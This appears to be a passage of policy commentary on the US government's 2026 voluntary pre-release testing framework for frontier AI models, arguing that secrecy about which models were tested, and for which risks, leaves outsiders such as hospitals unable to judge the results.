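The US government can now test models before their public release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement, but on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes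 this as a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

The government may therefore have good evidence about these models, and may have acted sensibly on it. Outsiders cannot tell, so knowing that officials allowed a model's release does little to help a hospital choose one. The officials could have tested whether the model helps with weapons or cyberattacks without testing its medical advice.

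Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon could be dangerous. But that does not justify withholding which models the government tested, for which risks, or what result would have led it to object. In late 2024 the Commerce Department's own testing institute and its British counterpart published reports on pre-release tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models, including scores and a description of the methods.
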